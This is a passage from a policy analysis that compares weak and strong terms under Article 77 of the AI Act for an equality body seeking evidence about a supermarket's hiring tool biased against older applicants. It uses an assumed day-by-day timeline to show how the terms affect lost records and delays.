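Under the strong terms, the authority's contact point forwards the request on the first day, along with an order to preserve evidence. Each company has ten working days to reply. If the contact point hasn't delivered the evidence by then, the equality body can demand it directly. The equality body also chooses the test inputs. The authority has 60 days to complete a test.

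The times below are assumptions rather than forecasts. The tool rejected the forty complainants at a steady rate over the 160 days before the request, and the supermarket deletes each record after 180 days. On day 75 the software company replaces the tool's language model, but the bias remains.

| Day | Weak terms | Strong terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | The authority receives the request | Both companies receive the request and the preservation order |
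| 14 | No answer | The supermarket's logs arrive |
| 15 | No answer | The equality body finds the gap in pass rates and demands the late technical file directly |
| 29 | No answer | The technical file arrives |
| 30 | The authority asks why the body needs individual records | The supermarket blames night-shift availability, and the body requests a test |
| 60 | The authority accepts the body's reasons and writes to the companies; about 10 complainants' records are gone | The body and the authority's engineers are preparing pairs of CVs |
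| 75 | The software company discards the old version | The software company keeps a copy of the old version |
| 90 | No evidence yet | The authority finishes testing the old version |
| 100 | The logs and file arrive without about 20 complainants' records | The body is using the test results |
| 101 | The body finds the gap | |
| 116 | The supermarket blames night-shift availability, and the body requests a test | |
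| 296 | The authority finishes a test of the new version | |

The equality body finds the gap under either set of terms. Even on day 100, the supermarket has about 4,900 applications on file, more than the 640 or so needed to detect a gap of 12 percentage points. But the weak terms delay the discovery by 86 days. If the supermarket would have stopped using the tool once shown the gap, the tool wrongly rejects more than 50 additional older applicants during the delay.

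The difference is greater when the body tries to prove what caused the gap. Under the weak terms, it gets its test results about seven months later, and they are for a version that never assessed the complainants, so the software company can argue that the old version worked differently. Half of the complainants also have no record of their own scores that the body could compare with the logs to check for tampering.

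A refusal would be worse. If the authority turned the request down on day 60 and the body went to court, the supermarket would have deleted all forty records by day 180. But a willing and well-staffed authority could work as quickly under the weak terms as under the strong ones, because the weak terms allow delay but don't require it.

Adding only the preservation order to the weak terms would save all forty records and the old version of the tool, though the body would still have to wait for them. The order should have an expiry date, because it would make the supermarket keep applicants' personal data for longer than it otherwise would. Unlike the AI Office, national authorities may need a new law to issue such an order, and so may an equality body that has no power of its own to question companies. Most of the other strong terms could go into a protocol between the agencies, since Article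 77 doesn't specify who decides whether the body needs the evidence, or prevent an authority from promising to answer within a set number of days.
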